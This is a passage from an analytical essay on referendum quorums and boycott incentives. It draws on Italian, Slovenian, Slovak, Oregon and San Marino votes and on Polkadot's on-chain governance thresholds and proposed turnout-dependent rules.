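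A 14-point fall in turnout implies a large boycott. Suppose half the electorate would vote without a quorum, 25% on each side. If supporters turn out as before, more than half of the opponents must be staying home. The result is then 25% to 11%, and the 36% turnout fails a 50% quorum. The participation quorum in the first Heidelberg experiment also cut turnout by 14 points, but the match is partly luck, and the approval quorum in that experiment reduced turnout too.

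Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the European estimate. A country's quorum may be *endogenous*, meaning that the conditions that affect turnout also affect the choice of rule. A parliament may require a minimum turnout because few people vote anyway, and the low turnout would then be wrongly attributed to the quorum. The estimate can also be too small. Serbia dropped its quorum shortly before a referendum that drew 30.65% turnout. If countries abandon their quorums when they expect few people to vote, turnout in votes without a quorum will be misleadingly low, and the quorum's effect will be underestimated. Statistical controls can allow for measured differences between votes, such as a general election on the same day, but not for the political mood in which a country chose its rule.

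National totals also don't show who stayed at home. If turnout is 14 points lower, the missing voters could all be opponents, or they could include supporters who thought the quorum was out of reach. Herrera and Mattozzi offer some evidence that most are opponents. In their list of recent referendums with quorums, turnout averages well below 10% on the no side and is much higher on the yes side, and the quorum is sometimes met and sometimes narrowly missed. Their model predicts this pattern when the status quo party doesn't campaign. They rightly call the examples suggestive, since a list of chosen cases can't show how common the pattern is.

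### Oregon's double majority

Comparing votes within one state removes many of the differences between countries. Oregon's 50% participation quorum for local property tax measures, known as the double majority, defeated 141 of the 1,117 measures Foley counted. According to Herrera and Mattozzi, 80% of the failed measures had a turnout above 40%, less than ten points short of the quorum.

A successful boycott can leave turnout just short of the quorum, but so can lukewarm interest in a school levy. If opponents stayed home to break the quorum, many measures should fall just below 50% turnout and few just above it. If people were merely indifferent, the number of measures should change smoothly across the threshold. A count of failed measures can't distinguish between these explanations because it leaves out the measures that met the quorum.

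Oregon has since given up most of the rule. In November 2008, voters approved Measure 56, which lets a simple majority decide property tax measures in May and November elections. The quorum still applies on other dates. Comparing the same districts before and after 2008 would be a better test than comparing countries, but the measures that faced the quorum were not a random sample even within Oregon. The quorum never applied to general elections in even-numbered years, so a district that feared low turnout could wait for one.

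### Two Italian referendums

Italian voters face a 50% participation quorum in referendums that repeal laws but not in those on constitutional reforms. On 8 and 9 June 2025, they voted on five proposals for repeal. Four concerned employment law, and the fifth would have cut the residence requirement for citizenship from ten years to five. Turnout was about 30.6%, so all five failed.

The parties' advice to voters followed the incentives. The opposition Democratic Party and the trade union behind the employment questions asked for yes votes. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni said she would go to the polling station but not collect the ballot papers. Voters who do this are not counted in turnout. Ignazio La Russa, the president of the Senate and a member of Meloni's party, said he would encourage people to stay at home.

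In March 2026 the Italian government needed votes to confirm a constitutional reform of the judiciary. The referendum had no quorum, both sides campaigned, and about 58.9% of the electorate voted. The no side won, according to the Associated Press's *Italian voters reject judicial reform in a setback for Premier Giorgia Meloni* (2026).

The difference of 28 points is twice the largest European estimate, but little of it can be confidently attributed to the quorum. The 2026 campaign became a contest over the government's record on the economy and the war in the Middle East, with a general election due the next year, whereas the 2025 questions dealt with matters such as compensation for unfair dismissal. In another pair of Italian votes, turnout was higher with a quorum. A constitutional referendum in October 2001, which had no quorum, drew about 34%, while the repeal referendums of June 2011,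 which had one and covered issues including nuclear power and water services, drew about 55%. Comparing only those two votes would suggest that a quorum raises turnout by 21 points.

In the 2025 vote, nearly nine in ten voters said yes on the employment questions, so about 27% of the electorate voted yes and about 3.5% voted no. Turnout was 19.4 points short of 50%. By the boycott arithmetic, absent opponents saved these laws by staying at home only if they made up between about 19% and 23% of the electorate.

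The group's size can be estimated from the 2022 election, when the parties of the governing coalition won about 44% of the vote on a 64% turnout, or roughly 28% of the electorate. If all of those voters had voted no, they would have won without the quorum's help. If only three-quarters had, their votes would have completed the quorum and they would have lost. Staying at home let the coalition avoid this risk without giving anything up, which is the advantage that Herrera and Mattozzi's status quo party gains from a quorum.

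On citizenship, abstention by opponents made no difference. About 65% of voters said yes, which is 20% of the electorate, and a proposal needs the support of at least 25% of the electorate to win a valid vote. Any group of opponents large enough to complete the quorum would therefore also have been large enough to defeat the proposal. The advice to abstain could have mattered only by keeping supporters at home.

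Slovakia's referendum of 4 July 2026 was further still from the boycott range. Turnout was 16.13% (TASR news agency, *Summary*, 2026), and 93.43% of those voting wanted to abolish Prime Minister Robert Fico's lifetime pension (Bulin, *A referendum on abolishing Prime Minister Ficoʼs lifetime pension failed in Slovakia*), so the yes vote was 15% of the electorate. To reach the quorum, opponents would have had to turn out another 34% of the electorate, and they would then have won by more than two to one.

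By contrast, no boycott could have defeated the 2011 Italian proposals. Turnout was 55% and about 95% of voters voted yes, so supporters alone made up more than half of the electorate.

### Slovenia's rejection quorum

Countries whose quorums count only one side's votes provide a different kind of evidence. Slovenia introduced a rejection quorum of a fifth of the electorate in 2013. At the same time, it barred referendums on taxes, treaties and emergency measures, and allowed only groups of at least 40,000 voters to demand a referendum (GOV.SI's *Referendum, popular initiative and the European Citizens’ Initiative* sets out the current rules). In *Constitutional Democracy in Slovenia between the Scylla and Charybdis*, Kambič (2016) describes the change as a move from an extremely liberal model to a considerably restrictive one.

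The table shows seven referendums, one of them from before the reform.

| Referendum | For the law | Against | Against, as a share of the electorate | Turnout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family code, March 2012 | 233,268 | 279,937 | 16.4% | 30.3% | law rejected, no quorum then |
| Archives, June 2014 | 64,571 | 133,347 | 7.8% | 11.7% | law stands |
| Same-sex marriage, December 2015 | 226,651 | 394,482 | 23.0% | 36.4% | law rejected |
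| Artists' pensions, May 2025 | 32,622 | 404,214 | 23.9% | 26.0% | law rejected |
| Assisted dying, November 2025 | 323,047 | 370,802 | 21.9% | 41.1% | law rejected |
| Parliamentary inquiries, October 2026 | 449,814 | 474,898 | 28.0% | 54.8% | law rejected |
| Economic and social reforms, December 2026 | about 340,000 | more than 480,000 | over 28% | 48.8% | law rejected |

The family code of 2012 would have survived under today's rule, because the votes against it were about 62,000 short of a fifth of eligible voters. A 50% participation quorum would have saved every law in the table except the one on parliamentary inquiries.

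A 50% turnout requirement could also have saved the law rejected by referendum in October 2026. Turnout was 54.8%, and the law's defenders made up 26.5% of the electorate (Primorske novice, *Tudi po današnji posodobitvi izidi referendumov nespremenjeni*, 2026). A boycott by fewer than one in five of them would have been enough to void the vote, and the law would have taken effect. Under the actual rule, they could only help the law by voting for it, and they fell about 25,000 votes short. Part of the high turnout was due to three consultative referendums held the same day.

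The campaign against the law focused on turnout. In *Kvorum*, an online game by the campaign group Danes je nov dan, the player steers neighbours past a sofa, a picnic and an ice-cream stand so that enough of them vote against all four proposals before the polls close. Under Italy's rule, the side defending the existing law spent the campaign telling people they did not have to vote.

### A boycott that failed

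In spring 2025 Prime Minister Robert Golob called on voters to boycott a referendum held under the rejection quorum (STA, *Opposition sees call for referendum boycott as inappropriate*, 2025). The referendum was on a law that gave extra pensions to distinguished artists. The Slovenian Democratic Party (SDS), then in opposition, had started the campaign for the vote.

Most of the law's defenders apparently did not vote, since only 32,622 people voted for it. Turnout was 25.99%, which would have voided the vote in Italy or Slovakia. But the law was rejected because 404,214 people voted against it, more than the 338,259 required, according to the official record of Slovenia's electoral commission, *Zapisnik o ugotovitvi izida glasovanja na zakonodajnem referendumu* (Državna volilna komisija, 2025).

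Golob's advice could have helped the law. Under such a rule, a vote for the law can never hurt it if everyone else's behaviour stays the same, but a government that doesn't campaign may make the vote so dull that its critics stay at home too. In 2014, only 7.8% of the electorate voted against the archives law. In Golob's case, the votes against the law exceeded the threshold by about 66,000. To outvote them, the government would have needed more than 370,000 extra votes.

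The assisted dying referendum, six months later, was closer. The law would have survived with about 48,000 more votes in favour, or with about 32,000 fewer against. Its defenders could therefore have won either by gaining votes or by keeping the votes against below the threshold, but a loud campaign for more votes could have ruled out the second option by bringing out more critics. Under a rejection quorum, a law's defenders no longer gain directly by staying at home, but they still face this tension whenever the critics are close to the threshold.

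By December 2026 the parties had changed places. Janez Janša of the SDS was prime minister, and trade unions had forced a referendum on a package that amended ten laws on health, pensions, housing and other matters. One contested provision limited social security contributions from salaries above €7,500 a month. The critics needed 339,525 votes, according to Mladina's *Volivci zavrnili interventni zakon!* (2026), and had more than 480,000 in a nearly complete count, according to Federalna's *Građani Slovenije na referendumu odbacili zakon o ekonomskim i socijalnim reformama* (2026). Turnout was 48.76%, according to Primorski dnevnik's *Zavrnjen ključni zakon slovenske vlade* (2026), about 1.2 points below the level at which a participation quorum of one half would have been met, so such a quorum would have saved the package.

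Oslobođenje's *Slovenci na referendumu oborili Janšin paket ekonomskih i socijalnih reformi* (2026) reports that Janša conceded and said the people who stayed at home had largely decided the law's fate. Whether he was right depends on what the absentees wanted. About 870,000 people did not vote, and the law's critics led by roughly 140,000 votes. Full turnout would have saved the law only if the absentees had favoured it by about 58 to 42, the reverse of the split among actual voters. The returns do not show whether they did.

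These cases fit the European estimate, which found no effect of approval quorums on turnout. In October 2026 the side the quorum favoured turned out almost as heavily as its rival. Taiwan's nuclear referendum in November was similar, with opponents casting votes equal to 23% of the electorate under an approval quorum. But the artists' pensions vote shows that leaders may still call a boycott where the rule does not directly reward it.

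### San Marino abolishes its threshold

An approval quorum can block a proposal even when nobody boycotts the vote. In October 2013, a proposal that San Marino apply for membership of the European Union won just over half the votes on a turnout of about 43%. It failed because it needed yes votes from 32% of the electorate and got only about 21%. The threshold was especially hard to reach because about a third of San Marino's registered voters live abroad and have to travel home to vote.

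In 2016 San Marino's voters chose to abolish the quorum. Five years later, a proposal to legalise abortion passed with about 77% of the vote on a turnout of 41%. Just under 32% of the electorate voted yes, so the proposal would have narrowly missed the threshold that stopped the European proposal.

Someone who wants major changes to have broad support might regret that outcome, but it gives little reason to fear a small faction. Nearly a third of all registered voters, including those abroad, is a much larger group than the one that passed Compound's Proposal 289.

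### When turning out gives away the vote

A boycott that reveals how people vote can also change the result by putting pressure on the other side's voters. This danger is greatest when nearly everyone who votes is on one side.

The best-known examples come from the Weimar Republic. In 1926 Germans voted on confiscating the property of the former royal houses, and in 1929 on repudiating Germany's responsibility for the First World War. Herrera and Mattozzi report yes votes of 93.3% and 94.5%. Both proposals failed because the constitution required the support of a majority of all eligible voters, and turnout was about 39% and 15%.

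| Referendum | Turnout | Share of votes on the larger side |
|---|---|---|
| Germany 1926 | about 39% | 93.3% yes |
| Germany 1929 | about 15% | 94.5% yes |
| Slovenia, May 2025 | 26.0% | 92.5% against the law |
| Slovakia, July 2026 (pension) | 16.1% | 93.4% yes |
| Slovenia, October 2026 | 54.8% | 51.4% against the law |

In Germany in 1926, a neighbour or employer who saw someone enter the polling station could be about 93% sure how that person voted. Being seen to vote was dangerous in the countryside. Conservative parties had told their followers to stay away, and landowners east of the Elbe pressured farm workers, who depended on them for work and housing, not to take part. In Slovenia in October 2026, seeing someone enter the polling station would have predicted their vote little better than a coin toss.

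The Weimar rule was an approval quorum of 50%, under which a no vote can never change the result, so opponents lost nothing by staying at home. If they all stayed at home, anyone who went to vote was publicly identified as a supporter, which could discourage supporters from voting. The theorem that approval quorums never reward staying at home doesn't cover this, because it assumes that one person's absence doesn't affect how others behave.

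Mild intimidation can be enough to make a boycott succeed when turnout is close to the quorum. Suppose the quorum is 50%, 52% of the electorate intends to vote yes, and every opponent stays away. The boycott alone would not be enough, because turnout would still be 52%. But if one supporter in 20 stays home to avoid being seen at the polling station, turnout falls to 49.4% and the proposal fails.

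Lists of who voted make such pressure easier to apply. At a meeting after Slovenia's May 2025 referendum, electoral commission member Marjan Jarkovič said that some polling station staff had allegedly checked the register during voting and told political parties who had voted. He called this a misuse of personal data. All the members agreed that future instructions to staff should expressly forbid it, according to the minutes of the meeting (Državna volilna komisija, *Zapisnik 11. seje Državne volilne komisije*, 2025).

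The minutes do not identify any party or motive. Parties often want to know which of their supporters have yet to vote so that they can remind them, and the information may have served that purpose. But in this referendum the prime minister had asked people to stay away, and more than nine in ten of those who voted rejected the government's law, so a list of those who took part was very nearly a list of people who had voted against the government.

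An approval or rejection quorum reduces this danger only if it persuades both sides to vote. It did so in Slovenia in October 2026 but not in May 2025. Any vote with lopsided turnout exposes voters, even without a quorum, but a participation quorum gives one side a standing reason to stay away.

### What the Venice Commission recommends

The Venice Commission's revised code advises against both participation and approval quorums, except for an approval quorum on fundamental constitutional questions. The field evidence best supports its advice against participation quorums. Turnout in the European data is lower under them, and in Italy members of the governing parties openly urged abstention.

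The Commission objects that under an approval quorum a clear majority can fall short and feel cheated. This objection has less evidence behind it but some good examples. In 2014 two-thirds of those who voted in a Slovenian referendum rejected a law, but it still took effect because they made up less than a twelfth of the electorate. The winning side in San Marino's 2013 vote also fell short, but with barely over half the votes it was hardly a clear majority.

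Few of the countries here follow the advice. Italy requires a high turnout to repeal an ordinary law but sets no minimum for changing its constitution. Slovenia uses its milder quorum for ordinary laws, but according to GOV.SI, a referendum on a constitutional amendment is valid only if a majority of all voters take part.

The Slovenian procedure for amendments would make a boycott unusually easy to organise. Parliament has 90 members, and an amendment needs the votes of 60. If it passes, any 30 members can demand a referendum within seven days. The 30 members who lost the vote could therefore call the referendum themselves and then advise their voters to stay at home. Of the seven referendums in the table, only the October 2026 one had turnout above one half, and that day's ballot included three other questions. With an approval quorum, which the Commission would accept in this case, the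 same 30 members would have more reason to ask their voters to vote no, because those votes could help defeat the amendment but could not help it pass.

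## Can a threshold that moves with turnout or stakes do better?

Boycotters exploit the abrupt cut-off of a fixed participation quorum. Several designs use a moving threshold instead, and the blockchain network Polkadot has used two of them. Holders of its token, DOT, vote on software changes and treasury spending.

### Adaptive quorum biasing

In a walkthrough written before the network's launch, Polkadot objected that minorities can break a fixed quorum, and recalled politicians who had jumped out of windows to do so. Its alternative, adaptive quorum biasing, had no minimum turnout. In the code that Parity, a company that develops Polkadot's software, published for the rule, a proposal from the public passes if

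no votes / √(tokens voting) < yes votes / √(all tokens).

If every token carries one vote, this simplifies to Y × √T > N, so the yes side needs more than 1/(1 + √T) of the votes cast. That threshold is 83% when 4% of all tokens vote, 67% when a quarter vote and 54% when three-quarters do. At full turnout, a simple majority is enough.

An extra no vote can never help the proposal under this formula. It raises N by one vote and Y × √T by at most half a vote, because the rate of increase is Y/(2√T) and Y cannot exceed T. An opposed faction of any size therefore gains nothing by staying home.

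The rule also makes capture harder, as long as somebody votes no. The table gives the share of all tokens that must vote yes. The last column applies to proposals that Polkadot's elected council backed unanimously. For these, the formula worked in reverse and made rejection harder at low turnout.

| No votes | Simple majority | Proposal from the public | Proposal from a unanimous council |
|---|---|---|---|
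| 0% | any | any | any |
| 1% | more than 1% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 10% | more than 10% | 18.7% | 3.7% |
| 30% | more than 30% | 36.7% | 21.5% |

In the poorly attended vote used earlier, where 3% vote yes and 10% vote no without the faction, this rule raises the critical size from just over 7% to nearly 16%. Compound's Proposal 289 would have needed about 1.4 million yes votes instead of the 682,191 it received. But if nobody votes no, a single token can pass a proposal. The rule also blocks many proposals that most voters want, since a 55% majority wins only if two-thirds of all tokens vote.

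The reversed formula made it easier for a faction with the council's support to win. With 3.7% of all tokens, such a faction could beat an opposition of 10%. According to Kusama's *Governance V1*, a guide from Polkadot's sister network, a council vote counted as unanimous if every member who voted was in favour, so an opposed member could have made the proposal easier to pass by not voting. To prevent such "soft" votes, the council had a prime member, whose vote also counted for anyone who failed to vote in time.

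### When a no vote backfired

The guarantee fails if tokens carry different weights, as they did on Polkadot. Voters could multiply their votes by agreeing to lock up their tokens after the referendum. Polkassembly's *Voting on a Referendum* lists multipliers from 0.1 for no lock to 6 for the longest lock. The formula applied these multipliers when counting votes but not when measuring turnout.

Both guides give the example of a vote with a supply of 1,500 DOT. John and Peter vote yes with 600 tokens at single weight, and JJ votes no with 150 tokens at triple weight. The count is 600 to 450 in favor, on a turnout of 750 tokens. The proposal fails because 450/√750, or 16.4, is greater than 600/√1,500, or 15.5.

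Ken, who has 600 tokens, has not voted. If Ken votes no without locking any tokens, Ken adds only 60 no votes but 600 tokens of turnout. The no side's figure becomes 510/√1,350, or 13.9, so Ken's no vote causes the proposal to pass. The same would happen if any opponent voted with at least 152 unlocked tokens, about 10% of the supply, so an opposing faction of that size gains by not voting.

Ken could avoid this by locking the tokens for one period, which would give the no side 1,050 votes. But single-weight votes can also backfire if other people lock for longer. Suppose holders of 600 tokens vote yes and holders of 530 vote no, all at six times normal weight, and the proposal narrowly fails. If holders of the remaining 370 tokens also vote no, but at single weight, the proposal passes. Indigo Protocol's *AQB & Minimum Quorum* describes a version of the formula that avoids the problem by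 defining turnout as yes votes plus no votes, so that turnout and votes are in the same units.

### Approval and support curves

Polkadot now tests a proposal's approval and support separately. *Approval* is the yes side's share of the weighted yes and no votes. *Support* is the share of all tokens, counted without multipliers, whose holders vote yes or formally abstain. Each must exceed a threshold that falls over a 28-day decision period. According to Polkadot, a proposal must then stay above both thresholds throughout a further "confirmation period" before it passes.

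Each type of decision has its own *track*, with its own pair of curves. Parity's *Enum Curve* allows a straight line, a staircase or a reciprocal curve of the form K/(x + S) − T, where x is the elapsed fraction of the decision period and K, S and T are constants. On the Root track, for the most powerful decisions, Polkadot puts the support threshold at 48.2% after one day, 25% after 14 and almost zero after 28. This matches the line

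support threshold = 50% × (1 − x).

The approval threshold starts at 100%, is about 93.5% after one day and ends at 50%. A reciprocal curve through these points is

approval threshold = 1/3 + 2/(9x + 3).

The last column of the table applies both thresholds to the same 3–10 vote, with every token at single weight.

| Day | Approval needed | Support needed | Faction needed for capture |
|---|---|---|---|
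| 1 | 93.5% | 48.2% | impossible |
| 7 | 71.4% | 37.5% | 34.5% |
| 14 | 60% | 25% | 22% |
| 21 | 53.8% | 12.5% | 9.5% |
| 28 | 50% | almost 0% | more than 7% |

A no vote lowers approval and leaves support unchanged, so it can never help a proposal, whatever its weight. Kusama's *Introduction to Polkadot OpenGov* explains that this is why support excludes no votes. In its example, 10 of 100 tokens vote yes at quadruple weight, 5 vote no at double weight and 20 abstain. Approval is 40/50, or 80%, and support is 30%. On day 10 of a Root referendum the thresholds are about 65.5% for approval and 32.1% for support, so the proposal does not yet pass. If support included no votes, it would be 35%, and the five opposing tokens would make the proposal pass.

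An opponent who formally abstains instead of staying away can still help the proposal, so voting no remains the safest choice, as Laruelle and Valenciano found for parliamentary quorums of this kind.

The curves protect mainly against quick capture. By the deadline, a Root proposal needs little more than a simple majority, and slides from the Polkadot Blockchain Academy show the support threshold for large spending requests also falling to just above zero. The critical size for a faction that can wait is therefore almost the same as it would be without a quorum. Only some tracks keep a floor on support, such as the 5% that Polkadot requires for urgent proposals approved by its technical experts.

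The confirmation period is a better defence against a late surge. If new no votes push approval below its threshold, the clock resets, and after day 28 the proposal fails immediately. Compound's opponents had at most 34 minutes to respond to the surge behind Proposal 289. Under this rule they would have had the whole confirmation period, whose length depends on the track.

### Inferring what non-voters want

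Polkadot's curves fall at the same pace whether a vote is close or one-sided. In *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (October 2026), Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova work out when the votes already cast are good enough evidence of what the whole electorate wants. Gehrlein and Valkanova work for Parity.

Their model has an odd number of voters, each of whom favours or opposes a proposal. A planner wants to do what the majority prefers and at first considers every possible number of supporters equally likely. Votes arrive at random times until a fixed deadline. On each date the planner adopts the side that is ahead or pays a small cost to wait for more votes. The best policy is to stop waiting once the lead reaches a threshold that depends on the number of votes cast and the date.

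The exact threshold has no simple formula, though a computer can find it by working backwards from the deadline. Bhatt and colleagues therefore derive an approximation that closes the vote when

d²/s × E/(E − s) ≥ c × (V − v)/(E − v).

Here d is the lead, s the number of votes cast, E the size of the electorate, V the number of votes expected by the deadline and v the number expected by now. The constant c depends on how often the planner is willing to adopt the wrong side. The left side measures the strength of the evidence, and the right side falls to zero at the deadline.

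For Polkadot, they count each account once, however many tokens it holds, and set E at 496 and V at 159. Their settings for an error tolerance of 2% imply that c is about 246, which gives these approximate leads:

| Votes cast | Day 1 | Day 11 | Day 21 | Day 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | impossible | 35 | 17 | 5 |
| 150 | 87 | 54 | 26 | 8 |
| 400 | 75 | 46 | 22 | 7 |

The required lead is largest at intermediate turnout. When few votes have been cast, the lead cannot exceed the number of votes, and when many have been cast, too few people remain to overturn it. The rule has no separate quorum, but the calculation creates one. On day 1, even a unanimous vote is not enough until about 64 accounts have taken part.

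With everyone else's votes fixed, a no vote does not usefully help the proposal. It can make the proposal pass sooner only if yes already leads by about twice the number of people who have yet to vote, and by then the outcome is certain.

### The Polkadot test

Bhatt and colleagues collected 1,824 Polkadot referendums from June 2023 to October 2025. After removing unsuitable cases, they set the rule's parameters on the earlier half and replayed the votes of the other 466. With a 2% tolerance, the rule ended the median referendum on day 11 of 28, when about 60% of its eventual voters had taken part. The median saving was 15 days, and the early decision differed from the one at the deadline in eight referendums (1.7%). A 1% tolerance saved 11.5 days and changed 1.3% of decisions, while a 10% tolerance saved 22 days and changed 11.6%.

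These percentages compare the rule with a majority of *accounts* at the deadline. The actual results, which depended on tokens and locks, disagreed with the account majority in about 17% of referendums. Adopting the rule as tested would therefore change many more outcomes than eight in 466, mostly because it would stop weighting votes by tokens. Counting accounts would also let one holder vote many times by opening extra accounts, unless Polkadot could verify that each belonged to a different person.

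The test reveals little about factions, because the model assumes that votes arrive independently of the rule. The people who cast the replayed votes faced Polkadot's existing curves. Bhatt and colleagues argue that the inference still holds if voters change their timing, provided supporters and opponents change alike. They think this plausible because their rule can end a vote early in either direction. They acknowledge that one side might rush to vote to shut out the other, or that a minority might wait for the threshold to fall and then close the vote in its favour.

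Under this formula, a faction of about 64 accounts, or 13% of the electorate, could settle a vote on day 1 before any opponent had taken part. A faction that waits can need fewer. Suppose the count on day 26 is 50 yes to 60 no, a lead too small to close the vote. If 22 yes supporters who had not yet voted then do so at once, yes leads 72 to 60 and the vote ends immediately, with no confirmation period in which opponents could respond. Those 22 accounts are about 4% of the electorate.

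Bhatt and colleagues propose testing these reactions in a laboratory and on randomly selected low-stakes referendums. They also suggest opening the vote to randomly chosen groups in turn, so that voters' timing would no longer reveal which side they were on. A faction's members could then no longer rush or wait together, but they could still decide together whether to vote when their turn came.

### Scaling the quorum to the stakes

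A threshold can also depend on the importance of the proposal. The quorum that Montenegro proposes for proposal i is

Q(i) = Q_base + α × σ(i),

where Q_base is the minimum quorum, such as 20%, σ(i) is an impact score between 0 and 1, and α sets how much the score matters. Montenegro presents this as an extension of Swiss practice, which requires a double majority for constitutional changes only. But the Swiss rule demands a broader majority, not a higher turnout, and Montenegro's quorum is a participation quorum.

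The proposals with the highest scores are therefore the easiest to boycott. If Q_base is 20% and α is 0.3, the quorum ranges from 20% to 50%. In the earlier well-attended vote of 32% to 23%, a boycott cannot succeed at the lowest score, but at the highest, opponents making up just over 5% of the electorate can defeat the majority by staying home. A higher score does make capture harder, raising the faction needed in the 3–10 vote from just over 7% of the electorate to 37%.

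Montenegro's deterrence theorem covers only capture, not the boycott. Herrera and Mattozzi's corrected quorum addresses the boycott by staying low enough for both sides to keep campaigning. An approval quorum scaled in the same way would protect important decisions from capture without rewarding a boycott.

Each side would also have a reason to fight over the score, since opponents planning a boycott want it high and a faction planning a capture wants it low. Montenegro places the scoring between the debate and the vote, at the stage that also checks whether a proposal is constitutional. The score combines the money involved, the number of people affected and how easily the decision can be reversed. Whoever estimates these inputs can move the quorum by up to 30 points in the example.

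Citizens set the weights of the three inputs through the same voting system, so a faction can change the weights to lower the quorum for its own proposal. Suppose the weights are equal and a faction wants to spend the whole budget irreversibly on something that affects few people. That proposal scores 2/3, so the quorum is 40% and the faction needs 27% of the electorate in the 3–10 vote. A proposal to change the weights costs nothing and is easy to undo but affects everyone, so it scores 1/3, which lowers the quorum to 30%, and a faction of 17% can pass it. If the faction puts all the weight on the number of people affected, its spending proposal then scores 0 and needs only slightly more than 7%, so 17% of the electorate can do in two votes what would otherwise take 27%. A fixed high threshold for changing the formula would prevent this.

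After a proposal passes, citizens can still veto it if enough of them register an objection, but Montenegro expects that threshold to be higher than the ordinary quorum. An opposition of 10% could not reach it alone.

Polkadot scales its thresholds by the amount requested rather than by a score. A request for up to 250 DOT goes to one track, and larger requests go to others with limits of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and one million DOT. The amount is hard to dispute, but a faction could split one large request into several smaller ones to get easier terms. Voters would have to notice that the requests belonged together.

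### Letting turnout decide who decides

In *Cloud Voting*, Gersbach and Kolleck (2026) use turnout to choose who decides. For certain yes-or-no questions, members of a randomly selected citizen panel can choose whether to vote, and parliament makes its own recommendation. A constitutional rule fixed in advance gives the final say to the panel or parliament, depending on how many panel members voted. In the simplest version, parliament decides if turnout is below a threshold, and the panel's majority decides otherwise.

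The reasoning is again statistical. In the model, people are more willing to inform themselves about issues that strongly affect them, and informed people are more likely to vote. High turnout therefore suggests that the issue matters and that the panel's majority is reliable. Parliament knows how important the issue is and has some information about the right policy, but it may be biased.

The best rule depends on parliament's bias. If the bias is small, citizens should decide only when turnout is above a single threshold. If it is so large that parliament always ignores its information, citizens should always decide. If it is moderate, parliament follows its prejudice on small issues and its information on large ones, so higher turnout is a sign that both parliament and citizens will decide better. Authority may then need to switch between them more than once as turnout rises.

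A faction that trusts parliament can gain by abstaining, because the threshold works like a participation quorum, with parliament deciding when turnout falls short. Suppose the panel has 1,000 members, the threshold is 400 votes, and parliament is expected to reject a proposal. Outside the faction, 300 members vote yes and 50 vote no. If the faction has between 50 and 249 members, the proposal passes if they vote no and fails if they stay at home. With 250 or more, they can defeat it by voting. Random selection stops the faction from packing the panel, but the faction needs only 5% of the panel to gain by abstaining.

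With several switches, a faction could also gain by turning out so that parliament decides. If parliament decides when 400 to 599 people vote, and citizens decide just below that range, 350 yes votes carry the proposal on their own. A faction of 50 to 249 opponents can defeat it by voting, even though they are outvoted.

Gersbach and Kolleck do not model this kind of conflict, because their citizens differ in how much an issue affects them but share one policy objective. Nobody wants to steer the decision away from the panel's majority to serve a different goal. They find that the best rule does at least as well as always trusting one institution, but this result assumes that participation is fixed, and they write that it is "not an equilibrium welfare guarantee". It therefore doesn't show that people would vote the same way once turnout determined which institution decides.

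Counting the winning side's votes instead of turnout would remove the reward for abstaining. If the panel's majority decided only when it had at least 200 votes, the 300 supporters in the first example would win whether or not the faction of 50 to 249 people voted. But this rule would discard some of the information Gersbach and Kolleck want to use. A vote of 190 to 180 would go to parliament, although 370 people thought the question worth voting on, while a vote of 200 to 0 would stand.
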